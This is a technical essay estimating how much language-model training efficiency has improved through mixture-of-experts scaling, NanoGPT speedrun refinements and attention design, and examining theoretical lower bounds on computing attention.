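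The methods classed as "compute-independent" were layer normalisation, rotary position encoding (which marks a token's position by rotating its query and key) and a faster implementation of attention. Together they gave a 3.5x gain in the smaller model but only 1.8x in the larger one, which was roughly twice the size, so it is hard to call the gain independent of compute. All the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, but the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge, so the methods may mostly have sped up early learning. With two model sizes and such short runs, the experiments give little evidence about which category a method belongs to, but they illustrate how far gains measured in small models can mislead in either direction.

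### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so the model can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test these models. They assume a gain of at most 2x in training, based on published comparisons. More recent work suggests the gain is larger and grows with scale.

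The idea that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks with scale comes from a 2022 study by Clark and colleagues, who concluded that these models would lose to ordinary dense models (ones that use every parameter on every token) beyond a certain size. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) argues that this result came from training every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models learn more slowly at first and need longer training to pull ahead, so with a fixed amount of text the largest ones are badly under-trained. When Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of text and allowed smaller experts, the mixture-of-experts model was better at every budget. It reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and by more than 40 beyond 10²⁵.

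Those numbers need some discounting because the 40x is an extrapolation over more than five orders of magnitude in training compute. The experiments covered over 100 models, but the largest had 3.7 billion parameters in total, with roughly one in 64 in use at a time, and the longest runs used 130 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, none reached 10²⁰ FLOPs. The fit also puts the irreducible loss at 0.47 and predicts a loss of 1.37 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, well below the irreducible loss of 1.8 to 1.9 that other groups find for ordinary web text. Irreducible loss varies with the text and tokeniser, but a gap this wide makes the predictions for the largest runs hard to trust.

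Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) probably give the better estimate in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained more than 300 models and tuned the learning rate and batch size to each budget, which Krajewski and colleagues had not done. They found that the gain rises as the share of active experts falls and as the budget grows, and that shrinking the experts helps only down to a certain size. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts per token, their formula predicts a gain of just over 7x at 10²² FLOPs.

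They then tested the prediction on a much larger run than any in the fit. A mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters were trained on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks against 44.0 for the dense one, with less than a seventh of the compute. On the refitted Chinchilla formula, a loss difference of 0.01 at this scale corresponds to roughly a 1.2x difference in compute, so the gain could be nearer 6x or 8x, but it is clearly more than 2x.

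The gain grows slowly with scale, though. By my reading of Tian and colleagues' constants, it rises by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute, which would take it from 7x at 10²² FLOPs to about 14x at 10²⁵. Krajewski and colleagues' figures imply about 15% per tenfold increase. By comparison, the transformer's gain over the LSTM has an exponent of 0.42, so it grows by about 160% per tenfold increase. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents, in which case the gain would not grow with scale.

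## What small refinements still yield

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that everything besides the transformer and the Chinchilla correction produced a combined gain of only about 2.6x. But developers keep finding changes worth a few percent, and a hundred changes of 3% would multiply to 19x if each kept its full value when combined with the others. The best public evidence on whether that happens comes from a contest to train one small model as fast as possible.

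### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) hosts the contest and publishes the code behind each record. Contestants have eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and must train a language model to a loss of 3.28 or lower on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 4%. Contestants can change almost anything except the training and test text, but they must repeat the run enough times to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target.

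The contest started in May 2024 from the researcher Andrej Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and needed 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. By March 2026, according to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a gain of about 31x. In June 2026 Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported 77.5 seconds, from a system that runs its own experiments. The pace varied a great deal along the way:

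| Period | Time at start | Time at end | Gain | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 15x | about 60x |
| January to July 2025 | 3.0 minutes | about 3.0 minutes | almost none | about 1x |
| July to October 2025 | 3.0 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 1.3x | 2.7x |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.3 minutes | 1.43 minutes | 1.6x | 3.2x |
| March to June 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 1.29 minutes | 1.1x | 1.5x |

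A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* had believed that the contest "had saturated" after the first 15x speedup. Progress resumed after the flat half-year, so a plateau of a few months is weak evidence that refinements have run out. The last row is the least reliable. Recursive compared its 77.5 seconds with a previous best of 79.7, a gain of about 3%, but identical code can run several percent faster or slower on different machines, and Recursive may not have used the same ones as earlier record holders.

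### Two winning changes

Muon, the contest's best-known invention, is an optimiser, so it doesn't change the model's layers. A few strong directions usually dominate the gradient G of a weight matrix, so an ordinary optimiser learns slowly in the others. G is itself a matrix and can be written as USVᵀ, where S lists the strength of each direction. Muon replaces G with roughly UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes their strengths nearly equal.

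Computing U and V exactly would take too long. Muon scales the matrix down and then applies the same step five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This works on each direction's strength separately. A strength of 0.01 becomes 0.034, then 0.118, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. A strength of 0.5 ends at 0.77, so a 50-fold difference shrinks to about 10%. Jordan estimates that Muon learns about 1.5 times as much per token as Adam, the usual optimiser, and adds less than 2% to the running time. Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and a week of adjustments brought it to 22.3. It also worked at a much larger scale, when two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

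The record of May 2026 shows what a late refinement looks like. djdumpling, a Yale student who worked with two classmates, started from an observation about attention. One of the value vectors that attention sums for a token is the token's own. When the layer adds the output back to the token's vector, some of what it adds is already there. The change, which the students adapted from a published method called exclusive self-attention, subtracts that part:

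y ← y − tanh(α) ⟨y, v̂⟩ v̂

Here y is the attention output, v̂ is the token's own value vector scaled to length one, and ⟨y, v̂⟩ is the component of y along v̂. Each attention head learns its own α, and tanh keeps the strength of the subtraction between −1 and 1. Every α starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it would without the subtraction.

Subtracting the whole component in three layers left the loss slightly above 3.28. When the heads learned how strongly to subtract it, their strengths settled between 0.08 and 0.96, which suggests they needed different amounts. Extending the change to six layers added only 36 learned numbers and improved the loss enough to drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps. Dropping those steps saved 1.64 seconds on the students' machine, but the extra arithmetic added back about two thirds of that time. The official record fell from about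 81.8 to 81.2 seconds.

djdumpling had tried about two dozen other ideas, and most made things worse. A feed-forward network of half the width trained about 13 seconds faster but missed the target loss by a wide margin. Training on short sequences first made each step faster, but the software had to recompile the model each time the length changed, and recompiling took more time than the faster steps saved. djdumpling concludes that an addition "only has to beat zero", while a replacement must beat a component that people have tuned for months.

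### Where the 31x came from

METR classified the idea behind every record by origin. Ideas imported directly from a paper or software library gave a 6.7x gain, substantial adaptations of existing work gave 3.0x, and ideas that contestants invented gave 1.6x. Measured in doublings, over half of the progress came from imported ideas and about a seventh from invented ones. Muon's first record accounts for about half of the progress from invented ideas.

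The 6.7x probably overstates the headroom for a frontier developer, because the baseline was a 2019 design and such a developer had probably already adopted most of the imported ideas. Invented ideas alone gave 1.6x in 22 months, or about 1.3x a year. Including every adapted idea raises the gain to 4.8x, or about 2.4x a year, but that is a generous estimate because some of the adapted ideas were probably in use elsewhere.

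Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later ones were inventions. One of these, which METR calls Bigram Hash Embedding, gives the model learned vectors for pairs of adjacent tokens and adds them inside its layers. METR attributes about 21x of the 31x to shallow or moderate work, such as tuning a setting or adopting a new library, which leaves only about 1.5x for deep ideas.

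Hans Gundlach, who led the study of the origins of algorithmic progress, also analysed the speedrun and found that its gains came almost entirely from fewer FLOPs. Better use of the hardware contributed only about 1.1x over the whole contest. Jordan's figures for January 2025 fit this. The number of tokens had fallen 13.7x, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, while the time had fallen about 15x. So most of the early progress came from better data efficiency, and the time per token hardly changed.

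The 1.1x is a net figure. Software changes gave about 1.33x in total, through a new version of PyTorch (the programming library the contestants use), lower-precision numbers and spreading the optimiser's work over all eight GPUs. Either other changes made each token slower to process, or the FLOP estimates, which Gundlach made with AI coding tools, are somewhat off.

Gundlach treats the contest as a stand-in for progress since GPT-2 in 2019 and spreads its 31x gain over that whole period, which gives about 1.6x a year at fixed model size and fixed data. Spreading the gain over the contest's 22 months would give 6.5x a year, but would count seven years of other people's research as two years' work. For 2019 to 2023, the four years both analyses cover, the speedrun rate implies a gain of about 6.8x, while the ablations imply only 2.85x. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks don't carry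 over to other models and that the ablations missed some innovations.

Whitfill's separate analysis gives a similar yearly rate for FLOPs. The totals since 2019 differ much more, about 707x for Whitfill and 75x for Gundlach. Whitfill's figure is a speedup on fixed hardware and includes faster software such as FlashAttention, which computes attention with fewer slow memory accesses, while Gundlach's is a reduction in cost.

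### Do speedrun gains carry over to larger models?

By the 6ND formula, the January 2025 run used about a millionth of Chinchilla's compute, so a trick could easily work there and fail in a large model. Jordan expects some of the tricks to fail this way, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. One example is a soft cap on the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, which contestants tightened for a gain of about 5%.

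Jordan ran the one direct test at an intermediate size, scaling the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the size of the contest model. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's replication, a 2.5x gain. The contest record that day was 3.4x to 3.8x faster than the baseline, so about 70% of the gain, measured in doublings, carried over to the larger model. If the same share of the whole 31x gain carried over, the gain at 1.5 billion parameters would be about 11x. That is probably optimistic, because later records are more closely tuned to the small model.

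The contest can also underrate useful methods. djdumpling's group tried several optimisers that keep slow-moving averages of past gradients, and blames their failure on the run ending before such averages become useful. One has an effective memory of tens of thousands of steps, while the whole contest run has about 1,450. A method that helps only late in training would fail here but might still help a frontier model, so the contest result is weak evidence about its value at that scale.

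Noise makes the smallest gains hard to confirm. The record code that preceded the Yale change took 85.9 seconds on rented H100s but about 81.8 on the official machine, a difference several times larger than the improvement that set the new record. Contestants control for this by comparing runs on the same hardware, but two years of tuning against one test set can still produce gains that appear only on that set. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes AI agents competing on a variant that allows only optimiser changes, and cautions that methods from such contests may not scale.

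### Byrnes's accounting

Steven Byrnes gives a much lower estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks the core learning algorithm has improved by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and well-chosen settings for it. He attributes 2x to 3x of this to mixture-of-experts models. Five refinements from Gundlach's paper, including better normalisation and position encoding, together contribute less than 1.5x. He allows another 2x for tricks the paper left out, and the upper figures multiply to 9x.

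The 3x figure for mixture-of-experts is probably too low. Tian and colleagues' experiment supports roughly 7x at 10²² FLOPs, which would raise the combined gain to about 21x, or nearly 1.5x a year. That is still far below the usual estimates of 3x or 4x a year.

Byrnes treats hardware efficiency separately because it has a ceiling, since a GPU cannot be more than 100% busy and a number cannot have less than one bit. nanochat, Karpathy's project for training a small chatbot cheaply, cut its training time from 3.04 to 2.91 hours by switching most of its arithmetic to 8-bit numbers, even though the model then learned slightly less per step. Only three more halvings are possible before numbers reach one bit. Byrnes guesses that such work could speed up a careless early program by 20x and a well-maintained one by perhaps 3x, but he does not believe the gains can keep compounding for years.

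He suspects that Amodei's estimate of 4x a year counts some of this work twice. Suppose a company's GPUs do useful work 60% of the time. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and that share drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company could call that a 1.5x gain in efficiency, but multiplying that gain by the larger number of chips would count the same improvement twice.

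To check his account, Byrnes uses the falling cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 on training its largest version. As Willison (2026) reports, Karpathy said in January 2026 that nanochat could beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. That is a fall of about 600x in seven years, or 2.5x a year. Byrnes suggests the following split:

| Source of saving | Factor | Per year over seven years |
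|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 1.3x |
| Better learning algorithm | 5x | 1.26x |
| Software and hardware optimisation | 2.5x | 1.14x |
| Better data | 8x | 1.35x |

The hardware factor follows from Epoch AI's estimate that FLOPs per dollar improve by 30% a year. The other three are guesses that multiply to the right total, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. The data factor is plausible because the tests measure knowledge and reasoning, and nanochat trains on text selected for its educational value.

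In 2024, Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $672. Gundlach attributes the fall from roughly $50,000 to 10x cheaper hardware, about 3x fewer FLOPs because better text needed fewer passes, and a remaining factor of a little over 2x from software. This replication kept the old GPT-2 design, and most of the speedrun's changes came after it. The cost then fell about 9x further, to $73. Some of that came from cheaper GPU time and better data, and the two milestones use different tests, but the size of the fall makes a 5x gain from the learning algorithm look reasonable. Karpathy says many of nanochat's recent improvements came from the speedrun.

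Byrnes has raised two of his estimates in response to comments. He raised the learning-algorithm gain from 3x–5x to 10x, and the mixture-of-experts gain from 2x to 3x after a reader pointed out that DeepSeek-V3's design has several improvements that Gundlach's paper does not discuss. Other commenters objected that Amodei may have meant 4x as today's rate, with slower progress before. Byrnes doubts this and thinks Amodei's view implies at least 3,000x over seven years.

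The speedrun is a harder problem for Byrnes, because the FLOPs needed fell by nearly 30x without any change in the data. He can reply that many of those tricks work only at one model size, and the 1.5-billion-parameter test partly supports him. He also gives no number for the methods that make long contexts practical. If those methods deserve a large factor, his total is too low, but neither the speedrun nor nanochat would show this, because both train small models and evaluate them on easy tests.

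### Refinements in frontier models

Developers of large models report bigger gains. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 scales about 2.5x more efficiently than K2 because of changes to attention, the connections between layers, the share of active experts, and the data recipe. A 2.5x gain takes about 11 months at Ho and colleagues' rate of one doubling every 8.4 months, and nearly two years at Gundlach's rate of 1.6x a year. Moonshot's figure includes the data changes and does not come from outside tests, so we can't tell from it how much the architecture alone improved, but it does suggest that refinement at large scale has not stopped.

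Moonshot gives a separate figure for one of these changes, attention residuals. In a normal transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so layer l receives

x_l = h₀ + h₁ + … + h_(l−1)

where h₀ is the token's initial vector and the others are the outputs of earlier layers. Each term has the same weight, and a late layer cannot ignore an early output that has become irrelevant. Attention residuals replace the plain sum with a weighted one. Each layer sets the weights as ordinary attention does, but compares its query with the outputs of earlier layers instead of with earlier tokens. The number of layers is small and fixed, so the extra cost doesn't grow with the square of the text length.

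Moonshot reports a gain of 1.25x, which is about a quarter of the 2.5x when measured in doublings. If the gains multiply, the other changes would have to supply the remaining 2x, but the ablations in the previous section give some reason to doubt that the gains fully multiply.

Hyper-connections address the same weakness differently. They replace the single running total with several parallel ones, and learned matrices mix these before and after each layer. Information from early layers can then travel along one path while later layers rewrite another. The mixing can be unstable, because if it amplifies the signal by 10% at each layer, the signal grows about 300-fold over 60 layers. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires the entries of the main mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to one. The mixing can then move information between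 the paths without increasing the total.

djdumpling's group tried DeepSeek's version in the speedrun, but it did not make it into their record. With 124 million parameters and under 1,500 steps, that is not much evidence about large models. Simpler changes to the connections between layers did help there. One record added direct links from early layers to late ones, in a pattern borrowed from image models, and doubled the learning rate, which together cut the time from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes. So contestants and large developers both found something to gain in the same part of the transformer, which had changed little since 2017.

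In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published series of losses before fine-tuning shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. Refinement may have continued during the flat years, because a developer can use a more efficient method to make a model cheaper instead of better, and we can't tell which happened from the loss without a compute figure. OpenAI also has little held-out text for the comparison, and a change of tokeniser between models may have affected the series.

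### If the rates hold, and if they decay

Efficiency gains of 1.6x a year would compound to about 10x in five years and 110x in ten. Byrnes's figure of 1.3x a year would give about 3.7x and 14x. These gains from refinement exclude any from new architectures, and they would multiply whatever developers gain from more hardware.

If the rate decays, the total has a limit. If each year brings 80% as many doublings as the year before, all future gains together equal five years at the initial rate, or about 10x starting from 1.6x a year and 3.7x starting from 1.3x. If each year brings only half as many doublings, the limit is two years at the initial rate, or 2.6x and 1.7x. So a modest change in the rate of decay matters more than the choice between Gundlach's starting rate and Byrnes's.

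The speedrun results are not enough to determine which decay rate is right. Gundlach expects progress on the speedrun to end eventually, but thinks training efficiency could still improve by several orders of magnitude if contestants made larger architectural changes. As runs get shorter, loading data and preparing the GPUs will take up a larger share of the measured time, so run time will become a poor measure of FLOPs saved.

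The work needed for further gains may be a better guide than the record times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two leading contestants and also had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% speedup, and most of the time went into ideas that failed. If that rate held, doubling the speed again would take about 1,100 hours, a little over half a year for one full-time researcher. METR calls its estimate very uncertain, and each gain probably takes more work as contestants use up the easier ideas. Experiments in this contest also need unusually little compute, because a full run takes less than two minutes on eight GPUs. A frontier developer has to repeat the promising ones at a much larger scale to find out which still work.

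## What attention costs and the proven limits on computing it more cheaply

Contests and ablations measure savings that people have already found. For attention, we can also calculate the most that a more efficient way of comparing tokens with each other could save, by counting the FLOPs in a layer and working out how much faster it would run without the ones used for those comparisons.

### The most that cheaper comparisons can save

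A standard dense transformer layer processes a context of N tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes two FLOPs per matrix entry, one multiplication and one addition. Attention uses four d × d matrices per token: three make the query, key and value, and one combines the outputs of the heads. Multiplying by these matrices takes 8d² FLOPs. The feed-forward network usually widens the vector to 4d numbers and narrows it again, which takes 16d². Together, these matrix multiplications take 24d² FLOPs per token, however long the text is.

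The comparisons come on top. The token at position i scores its query against i keys, at 2d FLOPs each across all the heads, then adds up i weighted values for another 2d each. The average position is N/2, so the average token takes 4d × N/2 = 2dN FLOPs. Making the comparisons free would therefore speed up the layer by

(24d² + 2dN) / 24d² = 1 + N/(12d)

The table uses d = 4,096. The last column is for a mixture-of-experts layer whose active experts use a quarter of the dense network's FLOPs, which changes the formula to 1 + N/(6d).

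| Context length | Comparisons as a share of FLOPs, dense layer | Largest speedup, dense layer | Largest speedup, mixture-of-experts layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 14% | 1.17x | 1.33x |
| 131,072 tokens | 73% | 3.7x | 6.3x |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 96% | 22x | 44x |

Mixture-of-experts layers raise attention's share because they reduce computation only in the feed-forward part. The quarter is an illustration, since a developer who uses the extra experts to improve quality, and has the active ones do as much computation as a dense network, leaves the share unchanged. Greater width lowers attention's share. At d = 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the dense limit falls from 3.7x to 2.3x.

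The formula leaves out the softmax, normalisation and the final conversion to probabilities, which add little computation in a large model. It assumes the software skips comparisons with later tokens, which the model isn't allowed to see. Training roughly triples both parts of the computation, so the ratio holds there too. The limit is higher, 1 + N/(6d) in a dense layer, when the model writes one more token at the end of a long text, because that token has N predecessors rather than the average of N/2.

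At the lengths where most training happens, attention takes a small share of the compute. Developers usually lengthen a model's context in a short later stage. Merrill and colleagues trained on up to 6 trillion tokens in the main stage and 100 billion in the stage that extended the context. A full-attention model of width 4,096 could be trained on the same number of tokens in each stage, with texts of 8,192 tokens in the main stage and 131,072 in the later one. If the comparisons took no compute, the two stages together would speed up by 1.21x.

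Olmo Hybrid's gain of 1.5x to 2x is consistent with this. The transformer it replaced already limited attention in three quarters of its layers to the latest 4,096 tokens. The hybrid gained by learning more from each token, which the formula doesn't limit.

### The cache

The key-value cache usually limits text generation before arithmetic does. In the configuration that Merrill and colleagues use for comparison, a layer has 32 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers each. The layer therefore stores 8,192 numbers per token, which take up 16 KiB at two bytes each, or 512 MiB for a context of 32,768 tokens.

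Three designs shrink the cache:

- Multi-query attention gives all the heads one shared set of keys and values. Each head still has its own query.
- Grouped-query attention shares a set among a few heads, for example eight sets for 32 heads.
- Multi-head latent attention stores one short vector per token, from which each head's key and value can be rebuilt with learned matrices.

The table applies them to a model with 32 such layers. The latent vector's length of 512 is an example.

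| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | One layer, 32,768 tokens | 32 layers, 32,768 tokens | 32 layers, 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for 32 heads | 8,192 | 512 MiB | 16 GiB | 512 GiB |
| Grouped-query, 8 sets | 2,048 | 128 MiB | 4 GiB | 128 GiB |
| Latent, 512 numbers | 512 | 32 MiB | 1 GiB | 32 GiB |
| Multi-query, 1 set | 256 | 16 MiB | 0.5 GiB | 16 GiB |

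An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the uncompressed cache for a single million-token conversation would fill about seven of them. Reading the cache is also slow, because each new token needs all of it. Each number in the uncompressed cache takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the GPU has to read about one byte per FLOP. An H100 can do roughly 300 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte, so when it generates one token at a time with a long context, it spends nearly all its time reading from memory.

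None of this reduces the 2dN. In multi-query attention, the 32 queries share keys, but each must still be scored against every earlier token. Latent attention can even add arithmetic. If the layer translates each query into the latent form to avoid rebuilding the keys, each head compares vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128, which takes about four times as much arithmetic. This is often worthwhile for generation, because the GPU has arithmetic capacity to spare.

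Sharing keys also lowers quality somewhat. Byrnes writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that multi-query attention made long contexts practical in 2019 but performed worse at any given length. He says grouped-query and latent attention recovered most of the loss. The loss fits the small experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, in which multi-query attention had a gain below 1x.

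### Why exact attention seems to need every comparison

Even if comparisons took no compute, a developer would gain at most a factor of 1 + N/(12d). Theorists have asked how far the compute for comparisons can be reduced, and their answer starts from a logic problem called satisfiability.

A k-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇", each with at most k variables, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the m variables satisfies all of them. Trying every choice takes about 2^m steps. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which k-SAT takes at least 2^((1−ε)m) steps. Roughly, if it is true, no algorithm is much faster than trying every choice when the clauses are long enough.

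Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, describes the standard way to turn this puzzle into a problem about pairs of vectors. The method splits the m variables into two halves, each with 2^(m/2) possible assignments. Each assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment already satisfies that clause and 1 if it doesn't. A pair of vectors, one from each half, solves the puzzle when no clause has a 1 in both.

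Zhou's example has the clauses "x₁ or y₁", "not x₁ or y₂" and "x₂ or not y₁". Setting x₁ false and x₂ true leaves only the first clause unsatisfied, which gives the vector (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ true and y₂ false leaves the other two unsatisfied, which gives (0, 1, 1). The vectors never have a 1 in the same place, so their dot product is zero and the two assignments together satisfy all three clauses. Finding such a pair, with one vector from each of two lists of N, is the Orthogonal Vectors problem, and the obvious method checks all N² pairs.

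A single attention calculation can do that search, using a reduction from *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026). For this problem, the reduction works as follows.

1. Use one list as the queries, and the other, with its signs flipped, as both the keys and the values. An orthogonal pair now scores 0 and every other pair scores −1 or less.
2. Multiply the queries by a number β, which makes the softmax concentrate on the best matches.
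3. Take the dot product of each output with its original query. The result is a weighted average of that query's scores, and it lies within (ln N)/β of the best one.
4. If β is above 2 ln N (about 28 for a million tokens), the error is less than a half. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives the best score exactly, and a 0 anywhere means that an orthogonal pair exists.

So a method that computed attention in N^1.9 steps would also find orthogonal vectors in about N^1.9 steps. With N = 2^(m/2), it would solve k-satisfiability in about 2^(0.95m) steps for every k, which SETH rules out.

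Duman Keles and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), computing attention over N tokens, exactly or in several approximate forms, takes close to N² steps. Alman and Song proved in 2023 that the time needed for a good approximation depends on B, the size of the largest entry in the queries and keys. When the vectors have about log N dimensions, the approximation takes almost linear time if B grows more slowly than √(log N), but close to N² steps under SETH if B grows that fast. They later proved that the same threshold applies to the gradients that training needs.

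Small entries help because the softmax exponentiates the scores, and a short polynomial approximates the exponential well when the scores are small. In the polynomial's squared term, for example, (q·k)² is a sum of products q_i q_j k_i k_j, and the k_i k_j part doesn't depend on the query. The layer can therefore sum k_i k_j times the value over all the keys once and reuse the totals for every query.

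With vectors of 20 numbers and scores between −1 and 1, a polynomial of degree four is accurate to about 2% and needs 10,626 such totals, far fewer than the million keys. Larger scores need a higher degree. At degree eight and above, the totals outnumber the keys, and the shortcut takes more computation than it saves.

Because √(log N) grows so slowly, from 2.6 at a thousand tokens to 3.7 at a million (with natural logarithms), nobody can use it to sort trained models into fast and slow ones. Sharp attention, where a query picks out a few tokens and ignores the rest, is still the hard case in real models, and diffuse attention is the easy one.

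### The hypothesis behind the proofs is false

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms in October 2026 that count the solutions of any k-SAT puzzle in 2^(o(m)) steps for each fixed k, so the exponent grows more slowly than m. These algorithms refute SETH and the weaker exponential time hypothesis.

Both companies released versions for the proof checker Lean, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, but the bound is still strong enough.

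The new satisfiability algorithms weaken the case for the lower bounds on attention but don't refute them. The original argument was that if satisfiability is hard, so is Orthogonal Vectors, and if Orthogonal Vectors is hard, so is attention. Only the first step no longer supports the bounds. A fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would give a fast one for satisfiability, but the reverse doesn't follow, and the new algorithms don't go through Orthogonal Vectors. The lower bounds now depend directly on the conjecture that Orthogonal Vectors needs close to N² steps. Chukhin notes that this conjecture remains open, and that the best known algorithm is only slightly faster than checking every pair.

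It is harder to say how far to trust this assumption, since several related ones were refuted within weeks of each other. In November, Fischer (2026) refuted another standard assumption in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, with a proof that came almost entirely from AI models. The hardness of Orthogonal Vectors for vectors of moderate length was one of the results that relied on the hyperclique hypothesis, and it has now lost that support.

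Fischer points out that algebraic algorithms, which add, subtract and multiply so that unwanted terms cancel, were responsible every time such a conjecture was undermined. Chukhin proves the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture for circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers. But these circuits are bad at cancellation, and need exponentially many gates just to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast algebraic algorithm.

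Theorists have also looked for a replacement for SETH. Zhou uses a new assumption about a special family of puzzles whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows. The October algorithms don't settle this case. Under the assumption, Orthogonal Vectors still needs close to N² steps, at least for algorithms that don't use randomness. The assumption has had little scrutiny.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, defend an older and weaker assumption, which rules out solving 3-SAT in 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. It is too weak to limit how fast attention can be computed, because even linear-time attention would give only a 2^(m/2) algorithm for satisfiability, which the assumption allows.

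Disproving the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture may make little practical difference. Alman and Vassilevska Williams broke the N² barrier for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, with an algorithm that takes on the order of N^1.9992 steps. At a million tokens, that exponent would save about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. A similarly small improvement for Orthogonal Vectors would remove the assumption behind the theorem but leave the computation attention needs almost unchanged.

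### What a fixed-size summary cannot keep

The limit on memory needs no unproven assumption. Suppose a model has to read a text and then repeat it word for word, using only a summary of b bits. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L texts of length L but only 2^b summaries. If V^L is larger than 2^b, at least two texts must produce the same summary. The model then continues both in the same way, so it gets at least one of them wrong. It can therefore copy every text only if L is at most b / log₂V, regardless of its update rule or how long it is trained.

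The limit is loose for the recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid. Its state has about 553,000 numbers, or 8.8 million bits. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so in principle one layer could hold an arbitrary text of about 530,000 tokens.

Real layers lose information much sooner, because they don't pack text efficiently. Each of the layer's 30 heads stores the past as a matrix that maps keys to values, and each key has 96 numbers. A head can keep at most 96 keys fully separate, because at most 96 directions can be at right angles in that space. After that, new entries interfere with old ones. If the heads divided the tokens perfectly among themselves, the layer could hold 2,880 tokens without interference.

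In *V-CoLA*, Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold in terms of information. Once a sequence has more than d tokens, the amount of information a d × d state loses grows in proportion to the sequence's length. They also measured this loss in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B by testing how well the final state could reproduce the value that each image token had written into it. As predicted, the retention rate fell as the sequence got longer, and it dropped below 20% in the deeper layers.

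The drop with depth is weaker evidence of a memory limit. When the researchers deleted every image token after layer 24, the model scored 2,402 on a test of image understanding, compared with 2,398 when they kept the tokens. The deep layers may have lost information about the image because it was no longer useful there.

Full attention avoids the problem because its cache grows with the text. The cache is also far bigger than the counting argument requires. With 32 layers and separate keys and values, it takes 512 KiB per token, about 250,000 times the 16.6 bits that identify the token. Almost all of that space holds results the model could recompute from the text if memory were scarcer than arithmetic. The memory limit therefore allows much more compression of the cache, as long as its size still grows with the text.

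### Savings that the limits leave open

The bounds on time restrict only the exponent, so they rule out N^1.9 but not N² divided by some factor, even one that grows with N. Zhou notes that they allow N²/(log N)^c for any fixed c. For a million tokens, log₂N is about 20, so with c = 2 the comparisons would take 400 times less computation. That would make the dense layer in the first table about 21x faster, out of a possible 22x.

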